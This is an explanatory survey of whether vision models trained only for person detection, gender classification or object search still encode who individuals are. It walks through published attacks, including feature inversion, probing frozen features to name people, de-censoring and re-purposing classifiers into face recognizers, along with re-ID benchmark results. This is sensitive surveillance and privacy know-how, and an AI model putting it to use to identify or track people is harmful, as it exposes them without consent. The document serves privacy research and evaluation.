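# Identity information inside models trained only to detect or redact people

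## What it means for a detector to encode who someone is

Person detection means finding people in an image and marking where they are, usually with a box and a confidence score. Recognition, also called identification, means matching a person to a stored record or a name. Operators describe many systems as doing only detection, and European and American privacy law treat the two tasks differently. But a neural network trained only to detect people may still compute intermediate values that depend on who is in the picture. The same issue arises with redaction models, which find faces, names or other personal details so that software can remove them.

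### From picture to count

A camera that counts visitors is an ordinary example. Axis (2025), a camera maker, offers two kinds of counting. One adds to a total whenever a person crosses a virtual line in a chosen direction, and the other estimates how many people are inside a marked area. Shops use the figures to plan staffing, and museums and libraries use them to secure public funding. The analysis runs on the camera, and the operator can switch off the video stream and store only the counts.

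Ultralytics, the company behind the current YOLO26 detector, makes a tool that counts people as they cross a line. A detector finds the people in each frame and drops any detection whose confidence falls below a threshold, 0.25 by default. A tracker then links boxes from one frame to the next and gives each linked series an ID. When a tracked box crosses the line, the Ultralytics code adds one to the "in" or "out" total and stores the ID in a list of people already counted. The ID is a serial number rather than a name, but even a simple counter has to match a person in one frame to the same person in the previous one.

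Nearly all the computation belongs to the detector. The developers of a counting model for Intel hardware, on Hugging Face's *Object Counting* page, describe counting as a "thin aggregation layer" on top of a general-purpose detector. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, set out how such a detector works:

1. The backbone, a long series of layers, turns the pixels into feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers, each measuring how strongly some learned pattern appears at that place in the picture. Certain layers halve the width and height of the grid, as Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026), in *YOLO26*, confirmed by tracing the source code, so the maps grow coarser with depth.
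2. The neck merges coarse maps with finer ones.
3. The head turns the merged maps into boxes and class scores, with separate parts for small, medium and large objects.

A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels enters the model as 1,228,800 numbers. By default, YOLO26 returns at most 300 detections, or 1,800 numbers. Each detection has six: four for the box, one for the confidence and one for the class, such as "person" or "car". The counter reduces these to two totals. The numbers the model computes at any layer between the picture and the detections are its features, or representation, at that layer.

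### How a recognition model differs

A re-identification (re-ID) model matches images of the same person across frames or cameras, with or without the person's name. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector first crops each person from the scene, and a network then turns the crop into an embedding, a fixed-length vector of features. The program compares the embedding of a new image, the query, with the embeddings of stored images, the gallery, and ranks the gallery by similarity. *Evolution of ReID* (2025) gives the matching rule as g* = argmin d(f(q), f(gᵢ)). The best match g* is the gallery image whose features are the smallest distance d from those of the query q.

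Some image always comes first in such a ranking, even if the person was never in the gallery, so a working system adds a match threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. If a query scores 0.82 against Anna and 0.41 against Ben, the system reports Anna. If the best score is 0.48, it reports no match.

The two models differ mostly in their training. A detector's training penalises misplaced boxes and wrong classes, so the correct output is the same for two different people standing in the same spot at the same size. Re-ID training penalises confusion between people. One common penalty, the triplet loss, takes an anchor image a, another image p of the same person and an image n of someone else, and computes max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + α). It reaches zero only when a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin α. Detection training neither rewards nor penalises this arrangement, because the detection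 loss depends only on the information in the features that the head uses. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a given detector's features separate individuals.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model encodes identity" can mean that its features distinguish people, that someone can reconstruct the picture from the features, or that the weights retain information about people in the training data. The people at risk and the potential attackers differ in each case.

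The counting camera's features distinguish a woman if those inside her box on Monday and Tuesday resemble each other more than they resemble other visitors' features. This can be true even if she was not in the training data and nobody can reconstruct her face from the features. To recognize her, an attacker needs the features, either stored or copied from the running model, and something to compare them with, such as the features the same model produces from another photograph of her. Even a log of feature vectors without names would let its holder link Monday's visit to Tuesday's.

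Reconstruction, or feature inversion, matters most where features leave the device. Azizian and Bajić (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection*, study a design in which a camera runs the first layers of a detector, YOLOv5m, and sends the features to a server that runs the rest. They distinguish three kinds of attacker by their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the camera's layers and weights, and can search for a picture that would produce the intercepted features. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and collect their features, but can train a second network on those pairs to turn features back into pictures. A query-free attacker can do neither, and uses the server's part of the model to build a substitute for the camera's part. In earlier experiments they cite, the black-box attack was almost as effective as the white-box one,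 so keeping the weights secret protects little if outsiders can still query the model.

An attacker who can reconstruct a good enough picture of each person can also tell people apart, by running ordinary face recognition on the reconstructions. The reverse does not follow, because a short vector may contain enough information to match two photographs of a person but too little to reconstruct either one.

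Memorisation concerns the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every new picture. A detector learns from photographs of particular people, and its weights may retain traces of them. The usual test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record or person was in the training data. An attack that went further, also cited by Azizian and Bajić, recovered the image of a person in the training data from a face recognition model, using the person's name and the model's confidence score. That result does not carry over directly to a person detector, which has no output for each name to guide the attack. Anyone who downloads a model has its weights and can attempt such attacks without access to any camera. The people at risk are those in the training set, who may never have been filmed by a camera running the detector.

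Someone who has only the outputs has much less information. Hourly totals reveal almost nothing about individuals. Boxes with track IDs reveal more. A receptionist who knows that Anna came in first, at 7:58, can attach her name to that morning's first track and follow her path until the track breaks. The receptionist identifies Anna through outside knowledge, and could do so even if the detector's features were identical for everybody.

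### How much information, and at which layer

Taken literally, the statement that a detector's features contain no identity information is almost always false. The reason is a theorem about mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) gives the definition I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Let X be the picture, Z₁ the features at one layer and Z₂ the features at the next, computed from Z₁ alone. The data processing inequality then states:

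I(X;Z₁) ≥ I(X;Z₂)

Processing can lose information about the picture but cannot add any. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) notes that most layers probably do lose some, because few of them are invertible. The same is true of information about identity. If P is the person, then P determines part of the picture X, X determines the first layer's output Z₁, and Z₁ determines the second layer's output Z₂, so I(P;Z₁) ≥ I(P;Z₂).

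A clear photograph of a face contains the person's identity, and an invertible layer would pass on all of it. Early layers come close to doing so. Azizian and Bajić cut YOLOv5m at a point where the features have 192 channels. By then, the width and height of a 640 × 640 picture have been halved three times, which gives 80 × 80 × 192 = 1,228,800 numbers, exactly as many as in the picture itself. Early layers therefore hold identity trivially, as they would even in a network that sorts photographs of people from photographs of trees.

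The inequality applies only between complete cuts through the network, each of which includes everything passed forward at that point. In a real detector, the neck takes in maps from several depths of the backbone, so a late layer depends on more than the layer just before it and can contain identity information that the deepest backbone map has lost.

Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Encryption with a fixed key is invertible, so an encrypted photograph has the same mutual information with the original as a plain copy, although nobody without the key can use it. It is therefore more useful to ask how easily someone can extract identity from a detector, and from which layer. The easiest method is to compare feature vectors by distance. A stronger method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts identity from the frozen features, though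 the strength of this evidence depends on how much the probe itself has learned.

Identifying one person among 1,000 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, or about ten yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A present-or-absent answer carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when both answers are equally likely. For a corridor with someone in it a tenth of the time, the average is 0.47 bits, all of it about whether anyone is present. If the detector answers "person" for all 1,000 candidates, the answer carries zero bits about which of them is there.

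Prior knowledge reduces the number of bits needed to identify someone. If the person is known to be one of eight people on a night shift, three bits are enough. Bounding boxes can supply some of these bits. If box height at a fixed camera reliably sorts visitors into four equally common groups by stature, it yields two bits and narrows 1,000 candidates to about 250. A detector's internal features could hold far more, since a vector of 512 numbers at eight bits each has room for 4,096 bits. Capacity is therefore seldom the obstacle, and identification depends on how many of those bits stay the same when the person returns in a different coat and different light.

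### Reading the scores

The experiments on identity repeatedly use two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also reflects how the other correct images rank. Balasubramanian averages the precision at the rank of each correct image for a query, then averages those results over all queries. If the gallery has two pictures of Anna and they rank first and fourth for a query of her, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average is 0.75. Ben's only gallery picture ranks second for his query, so his average is 0.5. Over the two queries, mAP is 62.5 on a scale of 100 and rank-1 accuracy is 50%.

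Detection research also uses the name mAP, but for a different measurement. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP for YOLO26, which measures how well the model finds and classifies objects and has no bearing on identity.

Re-ID scores can measure how usable a detector's features are for telling people apart. Loesch, Rabarisoa and Audigier (2022), in *End-to-End Person Search Sequentially Trained on Aggregated Dataset*, trained a network's shared layers for detection only. They then trained a re-ID branch on the features inside each person's box, keeping the shared layers fixed. With detection training on a single dataset, CUHK-SYSU, the version that shared the most layers reached 62.9 mAP on that dataset's test, with a gallery of 100 images. Adding detection images from other datasets, without using their identity labels, raised the score to 76.7. The score also rose with hand-drawn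 boxes, from 68.5 to 81.6, so better boxes do not explain the gain. The additional detection training had made the features more useful for telling people apart. Extracting the identity information still took considerable effort, since the branch included a full block of network layers and was trained on a set with 5,532 labelled identities.

Any such score should be reported with its chance level. Azizian and Bajić test face recognition with a gallery of 1,680 people, one photograph each, where a random guess is right 0.06% of the time. An accuracy of 5% would be 84 times chance, even though it would look like failure. The chance level also depends on which of the two scores is used. With 100 gallery images and one correct answer, random ordering gives a rank-1 accuracy of 1% but an mAP of about 5%. When a gallery has more images of some people than of others, the chance level varies by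 person too. In LTCC, a re-ID benchmark whose subjects change clothes, the test gallery has 7,050 images of 75 people, with between 4 and 589 images per person. A randomly drawn image is correct 8.4% of the time for the most photographed person and 0.06% for the least.

Finally, it matters whether the test includes strangers. In a closed-set test, every query shows someone enrolled in the gallery, and the system only has to pick the best match. In an open-set test, some queries show people who are not enrolled, and the system must reject them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US standards institute NIST, scores open-set searches by two error rates: the false negative rate, which is how often the system misses enrolled people, and the false positive rate, which is how often it matches strangers to someone in the gallery. Raising the match threshold lowers the false positive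 rate and raises the false negative rate.

The gap between the two tests can be wide. In *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026) tested a re-ID model with a closed-set rank-1 accuracy of 76.7% on LTCC. With the threshold set to let through 1% of strangers, the same model missed 42.0% of enrolled people. Even in iris recognition, NIST recorded a miss rate of 0.83% at rank 1 in one single-eye search among 500,000 enrolled people, but 11.3% once the threshold held false positives to one in a thousand. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tries to improve the rejection of strangers in face search by checking how highly other photographs of the top-ranked person score.

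At the error rates Yao and colleagues measured, a station camera that saw 10,000 people, ten of them enrolled, would find about six of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. An employer who knows that the person on camera is one of eight night-shift workers does not have this problem, because the list is short and complete. Closed-set accuracy is therefore a fair guide to what the employer could learn from a detector's features, but not to what the station camera's operator could learn.

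## A gender classifier that also learned to tell individuals apart

Song and Shmatikov (2019) named overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, which includes a closed-set test much like the employer's. They trained a network to sort faces by gender and found that an attacker who saw only its last-layer features could pick the right person out of 500 about a third of the time. They define overlearning as a model learning to represent sensitive attributes that are not part of its training objective and are statistically uncorrelated with the task.

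### Naming people from 64 numbers

The photographs came from FaceScrub, a collection of faces labelled with gender and identity. Some of its links had expired, leaving about 74,000 pictures of 500 people, and Song and Shmatikov shrank each picture to 50 × 50 pixels. Their network had three convolutional layers, with 16, 32 and 64 filters, followed by two fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units. A classifier predicted gender from the 64 outputs of the last layer.

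They write the model as M = C ∘ E. The encoder E turns a picture x into features z = E(x), and the classifier C turns z into the prediction. The attacker sees z but not x, as could happen if a camera ran E and a server ran C, the arrangement Azizian and Bajić studied for detectors. The attack has four steps:

1. Collect an auxiliary set of pictures with known identities.
2. Run each picture through E and store the features with the person's label.
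3. Train an attack model to predict the label from the features. Song and Shmatikov used a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units.
4. Apply the attack model to the intercepted z.

Since E stays frozen, the attack model is a probe. The gender classifier was right on 98.77% of test pictures, compared with 53.53% for always guessing the more common gender. The attack model identified the person correctly in 33.65% of test pictures, compared with 1.42% for always naming the most photographed person.

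Gender itself accounts for a little of this, because a person's identity determines their gender label. An attacker who knew only the gender could guess the most photographed man or woman and be right at most 2 × 1.42 = 2.84% of the time. With the features, an attacker could be right almost twelve times as often. Gender provides at most one of the roughly nine bits needed to pick one person out of 500.

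This dependence also means that identity does not strictly fit the definition of overlearning. Song and Shmatikov report a Cramér's V of 0.044 between gender and identity in FaceScrub, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person has a single gender label, the value must be 1. The discrepancy does not affect the attack's accuracy, but "uncorrelated" describes race and gender much better than identity and gender.

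The test conditions favoured the attacker. The auxiliary set was half the size of the training set, or about 59 labelled pictures per person, and everyone in the test was among the 500 people the attack model had trained on. The test therefore didn't measure whether the same features would distinguish people the attack model hadn't trained on.

### Race and authorship

Song and Shmatikov ran a similar attack for race on UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 face images. From the features of a gender classifier, the attack model inferred race correctly 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for guessing. They then trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and repeated the attack on faces of all four races. The attack's accuracy barely changed, at 61.95% for the network trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian. None of these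 networks could have used race as a shortcut to gender, because race never varied in their training data. The racial categories came from the attack model, which could infer race because the gender networks' features happened to differ between those categories.

Text models gave similar results. The attack model identified which of 137 people wrote a Yelp review 33.09% of the time, compared with 15.88% for guessing, using features from a network that predicted the review's score from 1 to 5. Using features from a network that predicted a Twitter user's age, it identified the author among 151 people 38.46% of the time, compared with 6.93% for guessing.

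The attack soon became a routine test. *ML-Doctor* (2021), a software framework, includes it alongside membership inference and other attacks, and tests it on five network architectures. But this version predicts sex and age, which are poor proxies for identity. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compares five models that turn brain scans into embeddings. A classifier could predict the patient's sex from all five models' embeddings, with balanced accuracy between 68% and 95% across two datasets. But the models ranked differently by how much they revealed about sex than by how easily someone could link two scans of the same patient.

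### Trying to remove identity

If features carry unwanted information, a developer can try to train it out, which Song and Shmatikov call censoring. They tested two methods. Adversarial training adds a discriminator D, a network that tries to predict the sensitive attribute s from z while the main model is still learning its task label y:

min over E, C · max over D of 𝔼[γ log p(s|z) − log p(y|z)]

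Training adjusts D to raise log p(s|z), the log-probability D assigns to the correct person. It adjusts E to lower that quantity and, together with C, to raise the log-probability of the correct gender. The weight γ sets how much hiding identity counts relative to predicting gender.

The other method puts a penalty on information and has no opponent. Training maximises

I(z;y) − β I(z;x) − λ I(z;s)

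where I is mutual information. The first term rewards information about gender, the β term penalises information about the picture in general, and the λ term penalises information about identity. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so the training uses a bound on them.

An attacker may be able to undo some of the censoring. Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack trains a separate network to identify people directly from pictures and uses its features, z_aux, as a target. It then trains a one-layer network T to minimise the squared distance ‖T(z) − z_aux‖², and trains the attack model on T(z). T's only input is z, so any gain comes from identity information in z that the direct attack missed.

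| FaceScrub gender classifier | Gender accuracy | Identity accuracy | Identity accuracy after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No censoring | 98.77% | 33.65% | – |
| Adversarial training | 97.90% | 30.23% | 40.37% |
| Information penalty | 97.66% | 10.61% | 16.40% |
| Guessing | 53.53% | 1.42% | – |

The adversarial row contains an error. Song and Shmatikov print a gain of 12.24 points from de-censoring, but the difference between 30.23% and 40.37% is 10.14. Their other printed gains match the accuracies to within a tenth of a point. The 40.37% is also higher than the 33.65% for uncensored features, which is possible because T was not applied to those features. Whichever number is wrong, adversarial training hid very little. The information penalty reduced the attack's success by about two thirds and gender accuracy by 1.11 points, and de-censoring restored a quarter of the attack's lost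 success.

Song and Shmatikov's results are more varied than their conclusion that censoring either fails or damages the model. For a network that sorted scenes into indoor and outdoor, the information penalty cut the attack's accuracy at inferring the exact scene type from 31.03% to 2.29%, close to the 1.37% for guessing. Accuracy on the main task fell by 1.59 points, and de-censoring raised the attack's accuracy only to 3.10%. On tweets, adversarial training reduced accuracy on age by 18 points, and the attack still inferred authorship with 34.27% accuracy. Raising γ to censor more strongly did not reliably help, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the attack more accurate.

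In adversarial training, the encoder learns to defeat the particular classifier it is trained against, a known weakness that later work has confirmed. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods, meant to preserve the activity and hide the person, on motion recordings from people's phones. It scored each attack on identity by how far it beat guessing. The classifiers used in training scored between 0% and 7.3%, while new classifiers trained after the encoder was fixed scored between 30.8% and 49.8%. A developer who reports only the training classifier's accuracy will greatly overstate the protection.

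A fresh attacker is still not enough if the test covers only known people. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) studied a network that transcribes speech. A classifier using the network's features could name the speaker among 251 known people 46.3% of the time, another instance of overlearning, and adversarial training reduced this to 2.5%. They then tested whether the features could be used to tell if two recordings came from the same person, using speakers outside that group. Adversarial training lowered the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where misses and false matches are equally common, from 23.07% to 19.56%. The censored features were therefore slightly better than the uncensored ones for recognizing strangers.

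More recent research tries to erase an attribute from features after training. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) compares several methods and finds that linear ones keep the features useful but leak the attribute, while earlier nonlinear ones erase it but lose much of the usefulness. On synthetic data, the paper's new method erased the attribute completely and kept the features highly useful. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) also targets nonlinear attackers, and reports that erasure reduces usefulness less when the features come from more capable models. These results weaken the case that censoring must ruin a model. Attacks have also improved. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes one related to de-censoring, in which a student network learns to turn protected face templates back into something close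 to ordinary face embeddings. Those templates are meant for recognition, though, so they have to contain identity in some form.

### Re-purposing the whole model

Someone who has the gender classifier's weights can also retrain it to identify people. Song and Shmatikov kept the convolutional layers, replaced the fully connected ones with new random layers, and trained the resulting model on identity using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training. With 2% of the data, or two to three pictures per person, the re-purposed FaceScrub model was 7.01 points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same data. The advantage was 15.07 points with 4% of the data and 9.43 points with 10%.

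They write that re-purposed models always outperform those trained from scratch, but on medical records, where the new task was to infer a patient's age, their re-purposed models did worse at three of the five sizes. Re-purposing is also weaker evidence about the original model than the frozen-feature attack, because further training changes the weights. It shows that a gender classifier is a good starting point for a face recognizer, which matters mainly to an attacker with few labelled pictures.

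Censoring the last layer does not prevent this, since the attacker can build on an earlier one. Song and Shmatikov therefore censored each layer of the FaceScrub network in turn. At γ = 1, censoring the first or third convolutional layer lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, leaving the classifier no better than guessing. With a milder γ = 0.5 on the third convolutional layer, gender accuracy fell by only 0.64 points, and re-purposing from any layer gained at most 1.49 points over training from scratch. With the same setting on the last layer, the best gain was 7.42 points.

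### Why the information is there

Song and Shmatikov looked for the cause by comparing the gender network with one trained to identify people. They used linear centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same pictures. The early layers of the two networks became very similar early in training and stayed that way. On FaceScrub, even the later layers were similar. They conjecture that varied training data pushes a network towards general-purpose features. To support this, they trained gender classifiers on 50 people and on 500, with the same number of pictures. The features of the 500-person network moved further from their random starting point. This evidence is indirect, because distance from the starting point does not measure how well the features identify anyone.

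A psychology experiment has better controls. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, trained a network to label facial expressions, froze it, and attached a single linear layer to identify 70 people from a different collection of photographs. They trained the linear layer on two camera angles and tested it on a third. It reached 20.2% accuracy, compared with 1.42% for chance and 6.31% for a linear layer applied directly to the pixels. Features from the last block of an untrained network gave 6.10%, so the expression training had made identity easier to read. Accuracy also rose with depth, from 9.56% at the first layer. The later layers made identity information easier for a simple probe to extract, though they added none.

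Schwartz and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to sort aerial photographs of land into 21 types. Its training data contained no faces, yet its features identified the 70 people 29.6% of the time, more often than the expression network's did. Some of what Song and Shmatikov attribute to learning about gender may therefore come from training on images of any kind. They compared their attack with guessing, and a network trained on something other than faces would have been a more demanding comparison.

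The width of the feature layer also affects how much unneeded information a network keeps. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) used an artificial task in which the variables that determined the correct answer were known exactly. Networks with a narrow feature layer kept little beyond what the answer required. Widening the layer raised recovery of an unneeded variable by 0.113. Song and Shmatikov's last layer had 64 numbers for a two-way choice, which left plenty of room for detail that the gender label did not need.

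### Whether overlearning is unavoidable

Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks: there may be no set of features that determines the gender of a face accurately without also revealing race or identity. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, object that this rested on too few tasks, attributes and censoring techniques, and they replace it with a theorem. They start from what the task label Y reveals by itself, which they call fundamental leakage. The 2.84% that gender alone allows on FaceScrub is an example. Features Z meet their standard at level γ, which here is a bound on leakage and not the censoring weight, if for every attribute S

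Pr[guess S from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S from Y] ≤ 2^γ

If every label has some probability of being correct for every input, as with subjective labels such as "attractive", no features can meet the standard at level γ and also carry more than γ bits of useful information about the label. If the features double the accuracy of guessing the label, they also nearly double the accuracy of guessing some attribute, beyond what the label reveals. In experiments with 12 facial attributes, Stadler and colleagues found at least one such leak for every task. When they censored the attribute that leaked most, another attribute leaked more.

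The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute need not be identity. The guarantee also doesn't hold when the picture fully determines the label, because the features can then consist of the label alone and reveal nothing else. Detecting whether a person is in view comes close to this case, apart from hard examples such as a mannequin or a figure half hidden behind a door. So the theorem doesn't rule out an accurate detector whose late features are useless for telling people apart.

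A model's accuracy on its task cannot show whether it has also learned to tell individuals apart. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that added one extra number to a face classifier's features. The number encoded an attribute such as hair colour, and the classifier ignored it, so the predictions stayed exactly the same. Across 39 attributes outside the classifier's task, the average score of a linear probe for the attribute rose by 0.137 to 1, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was therefore already about 0.86 before the change.

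### How far the result carries over to detectors

Gender classification rewards a network for treating some people differently from others, while detection training does not. The FaceScrub network was also given only faces that filled the frame, while a detector often has to find people who are small, turned away or partly hidden. However, detection networks are far larger than Song and Shmatikov's and have wider features. Schwartz and colleagues' land-use network was not rewarded for distinguishing people either.

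The strongest recent evidence for interpreting closed-set results cautiously comes from general image encoders. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested four: CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions; DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled pictures; and SSCD, which finds copies of an image. They trained a linear probe on 320 people, set the match threshold on 80 others, aiming for one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and tested the probe on 80 new people. On celebrity photographs, with 16 pictures per person to learn from, the probe accepted 5.7% of true matches for DINOv2, 6.8% for DINOv3, 9.8% for SSCD and 19.8% for CLIP. With ArcFace, a face recognition model, it accepted 94.0%.

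George and colleagues describe this as minimal access to identity. They work at Persona, an identity verification company, and note that many firms in their field want image tools that do not count as biometric. At that threshold, a random score would accept 0.01% of true matches, so even DINOv2 is hundreds of times better than chance. The celebrity test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. George and colleagues then removed from the features the directions along which people's averages differ most. This lowered DINOv3's figure to 2.8% but CLIP's only to 13.0%.

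They also checked where the similarity between two portraits came from. For ArcFace, covering the face reduced the similarity much more than covering an equal area of background. For the general encoders, the two had about the same effect. Song and Shmatikov didn't run this check, so some of their 33.65% may reflect hair, clothing or the setting of a photograph.

The practical gap between the models is still large. Suppose the station camera compares 10,000 passers-by with one wanted person, who is among them. At the intended threshold, each model would raise about one false alarm. ArcFace would find the person about 94 times in 100, CLIP about 20 times and DINOv2 about 6.

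## Object-search models trained without any pictures of people

Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier learned from faces, but Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, removed all images of people from the training data. They trained image models to search video for particular objects, then tested whether the models could also match people. A model trained without images of people scored 86.8 mAP at finding a person again in video clips, compared with 88.7 for one trained on images of about 1,800 people.

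Leaving people out of the training data therefore does little to stop this kind of model from re-identifying them. However, these models were trained to tell individual objects apart, unlike detection models, and the video clips were an easy test.

### How instance search works

Instance search finds a particular object in a collection of images or video, starting from an example picture. A detector can find every car in a week of street footage, while instance search looks for one car. Police can use it to follow a vehicle or a bag through recordings that nobody has time to watch. The system that Nguyen and colleagues studied works in four steps:

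1. **Segment.** A segmentation model outlines each object and removes the background.
2. **Embed.** A network turns the isolated object into an embedding of 512 numbers.
3. **Index.** The system stores the embeddings in a searchable index.
4. **Query.** The user supplies a picture of the wanted object. The system embeds it and ranks the index by similarity.

Person re-ID follows much the same steps, but only for people.

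The embedding network learns by minimising the multi-similarity loss. Each training batch has m pictures, labelled by which individual object they show. For each picture i, the method selects two groups. The hard positives Pᵢ show the same object but have embeddings that are not similar enough, and the hard negatives Nᵢ show other objects but have embeddings that are too similar. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between embeddings i and j, the loss is

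L_MS = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (1/α) log(1 + Σ_{j∈Pᵢ} e^{−α(sᵢⱼ − b)}) + (1/β) log(1 + Σ_{j∈Nᵢ} e^{β(sᵢⱼ − b)}) ]

The first term falls as pictures of the same object become more similar, and the second falls as pictures of different objects become less similar. The constant b is the similarity around which the penalties start to grow, and α and β control how sharply they grow. With b = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 10, a second picture of the same suitcase adds 0.52 to the loss for that picture at a similarity of 0.2, but only 0.19 at 0.9. A picture of a different suitcase adds 0.30 at a similarity of 0.8 and almost nothing at 0.2.

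To reduce this loss, the network has to pick up the scratches, stickers and colours that separate one suitcase from another.

### Two training sets of equal size

The training pictures came from YouTube-VIS, a collection of video clips in which every object has an outline. The 2022 version has 8,430 labelled objects in 40 categories, and about 2,000 of them are people. Nguyen and colleagues made one training set with people and one without, then randomly removed non-person objects from the set with people until the two were about the same size.

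| | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 92,941 | 92,954 |
| Different objects | 3,308 | 3,304 |
| People among them | 1,792 | 0 |

They trained four network designs on each set and supplied correct outlines in the tests, so that segmentation errors would not affect the comparison. They trained one design, CLIP, in two ways. The first started from CLIP's published weights and fine-tuned them, and the second started from random weights. They then tested how well each model could find people in four collections. The YouTube-VIS test clips and OVIS, a set of clips with heavily obscured objects, are ordinary video. CUHK03 and Market-1501 are re-ID benchmarks made from low-resolution surveillance pictures. The scores are mAP for person queries:

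| CLIP model | YouTube-VIS | OVIS | CUHK03 | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with people | 88.7 | 68.4 | 34.7 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuned without people | 86.8 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 23.5 |
| From scratch without people | 78.4 | 57.2 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 44.6 | 22.9 | 14.7 |

Training without pictures of people lowered the fine-tuned CLIP model's scores by 0.9 to 2.8 points. The other three designs lost 2.5 to 3.4 points on YouTube-VIS. The largest drop on any test was 4.9 points, for the EVA-02 design on Market-1501. The CLIP model trained without people still found them about as well as the kinds of objects it had trained on. It scored 86.8 for people and 89.9 for other objects on YouTube-VIS, and 66.9 for people and 63.5 for other objects on OVIS.

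The set without people also has about twice as many other objects, 3,304 against roughly 1,500, and this variety may have made up for some of what the model lost by not training on people. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing people with other objects, which is the choice a developer with a fixed training budget would face.

### What CLIP had already learned

CLIP's original training data included pictures of people, so the fine-tuned model was still trained partly on them. Balasubramanian notes that CLIP was trained on about 400 million captioned pictures from the web and that its features encode clothing and accessories. Some of the 86.8 may come from that earlier training.

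The from-scratch run controls for CLIP's pretraining, which included people. The network trained on about 93,000 pictures, none of them labelled as people, and still reached 78.4 on YouTube-VIS, ten points above the published CLIP weights. On CUHK03, though, it scored 19.6, slightly below the 22.9 that CLIP scored before fine-tuning. Adding people to its training set raised its score by at most 1.3 points on any test. Training on objects alone is enough to produce the ability, but the best surveillance scores also depended on pretraining that included people.

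CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning is less clear. Balasubramanian tested the same design without fine-tuning and measured only 0.43 mAP on Market-1501 and 0.29 on CUHK03, where Nguyen and colleagues measured 14.7 and 22.9. Random ordering would score about 0.29 on CUHK03. Balasubramanian's pictures included the background, but this seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The disagreement affects estimates of how much fine-tuning improved CLIP, but not the scores after fine-tuning.

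### From video clips to surveillance cameras

The YouTube-VIS scores overstate how well the models re-identify people. YouTube-VIS labels each object only within a single clip, so the correct matches for a query are other frames of the same video. The person is wearing the same clothes in the same light and may have moved only a step or two. This is close to what a tracker does when it links boxes from frame to frame. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for a simple colour histogram or an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the task is easy.

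The surveillance benchmarks require matching people across cameras. CUHK03 shows each person from two cameras, and Market-1501 uses six cameras in front of a campus supermarket. The model trained without pictures of people scored 33.8 on CUHK03 and 23.5 on Market-1501, both far above chance. Market-1501 has about 20,000 gallery images, with an average of 21 per person, so random ordering would score about 0.15.

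Dedicated re-ID systems do much better on these benchmarks. *ANFI* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.7 on Market-1501 and 90.7 on CUHK03 for a system that adjusts each embedding using similar images in the gallery. It lists 89.6 and 81.6 for CLIP-ReID, which fine-tunes CLIP on labelled people and embeds each picture separately. But these systems trained on pictures of people from the test cameras, while the object-search model trained on no pictures from those cameras.

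*DiffReID* (2026) gives a fairer comparison by reporting scores for re-ID models trained on people in one dataset and tested on another. The re-ID models below were trained on MSMT17, which has images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras.

| Model | Training data | CUHK03 | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-search CLIP | Objects only | 33.8 | 23.5 |
| PAT | People in MSMT17 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| OGNorm | People in MSMT17 | 28.5 | 54.5 |
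| CLIP-ReID | People in MSMT17 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| DiffReID | People in MSMT17 | 40.7 | 54.2 |

On CUHK03, the object-search model beat two systems built for re-ID and came within about seven points of the best system in the table. On Market-1501, it scored less than half as high as any of them. The CUHK03 comparison is inexact because Nguyen and colleagues removed the background and used hand-labelled boxes to get the score of 33.8. With automatically detected boxes, the score was 32.8.

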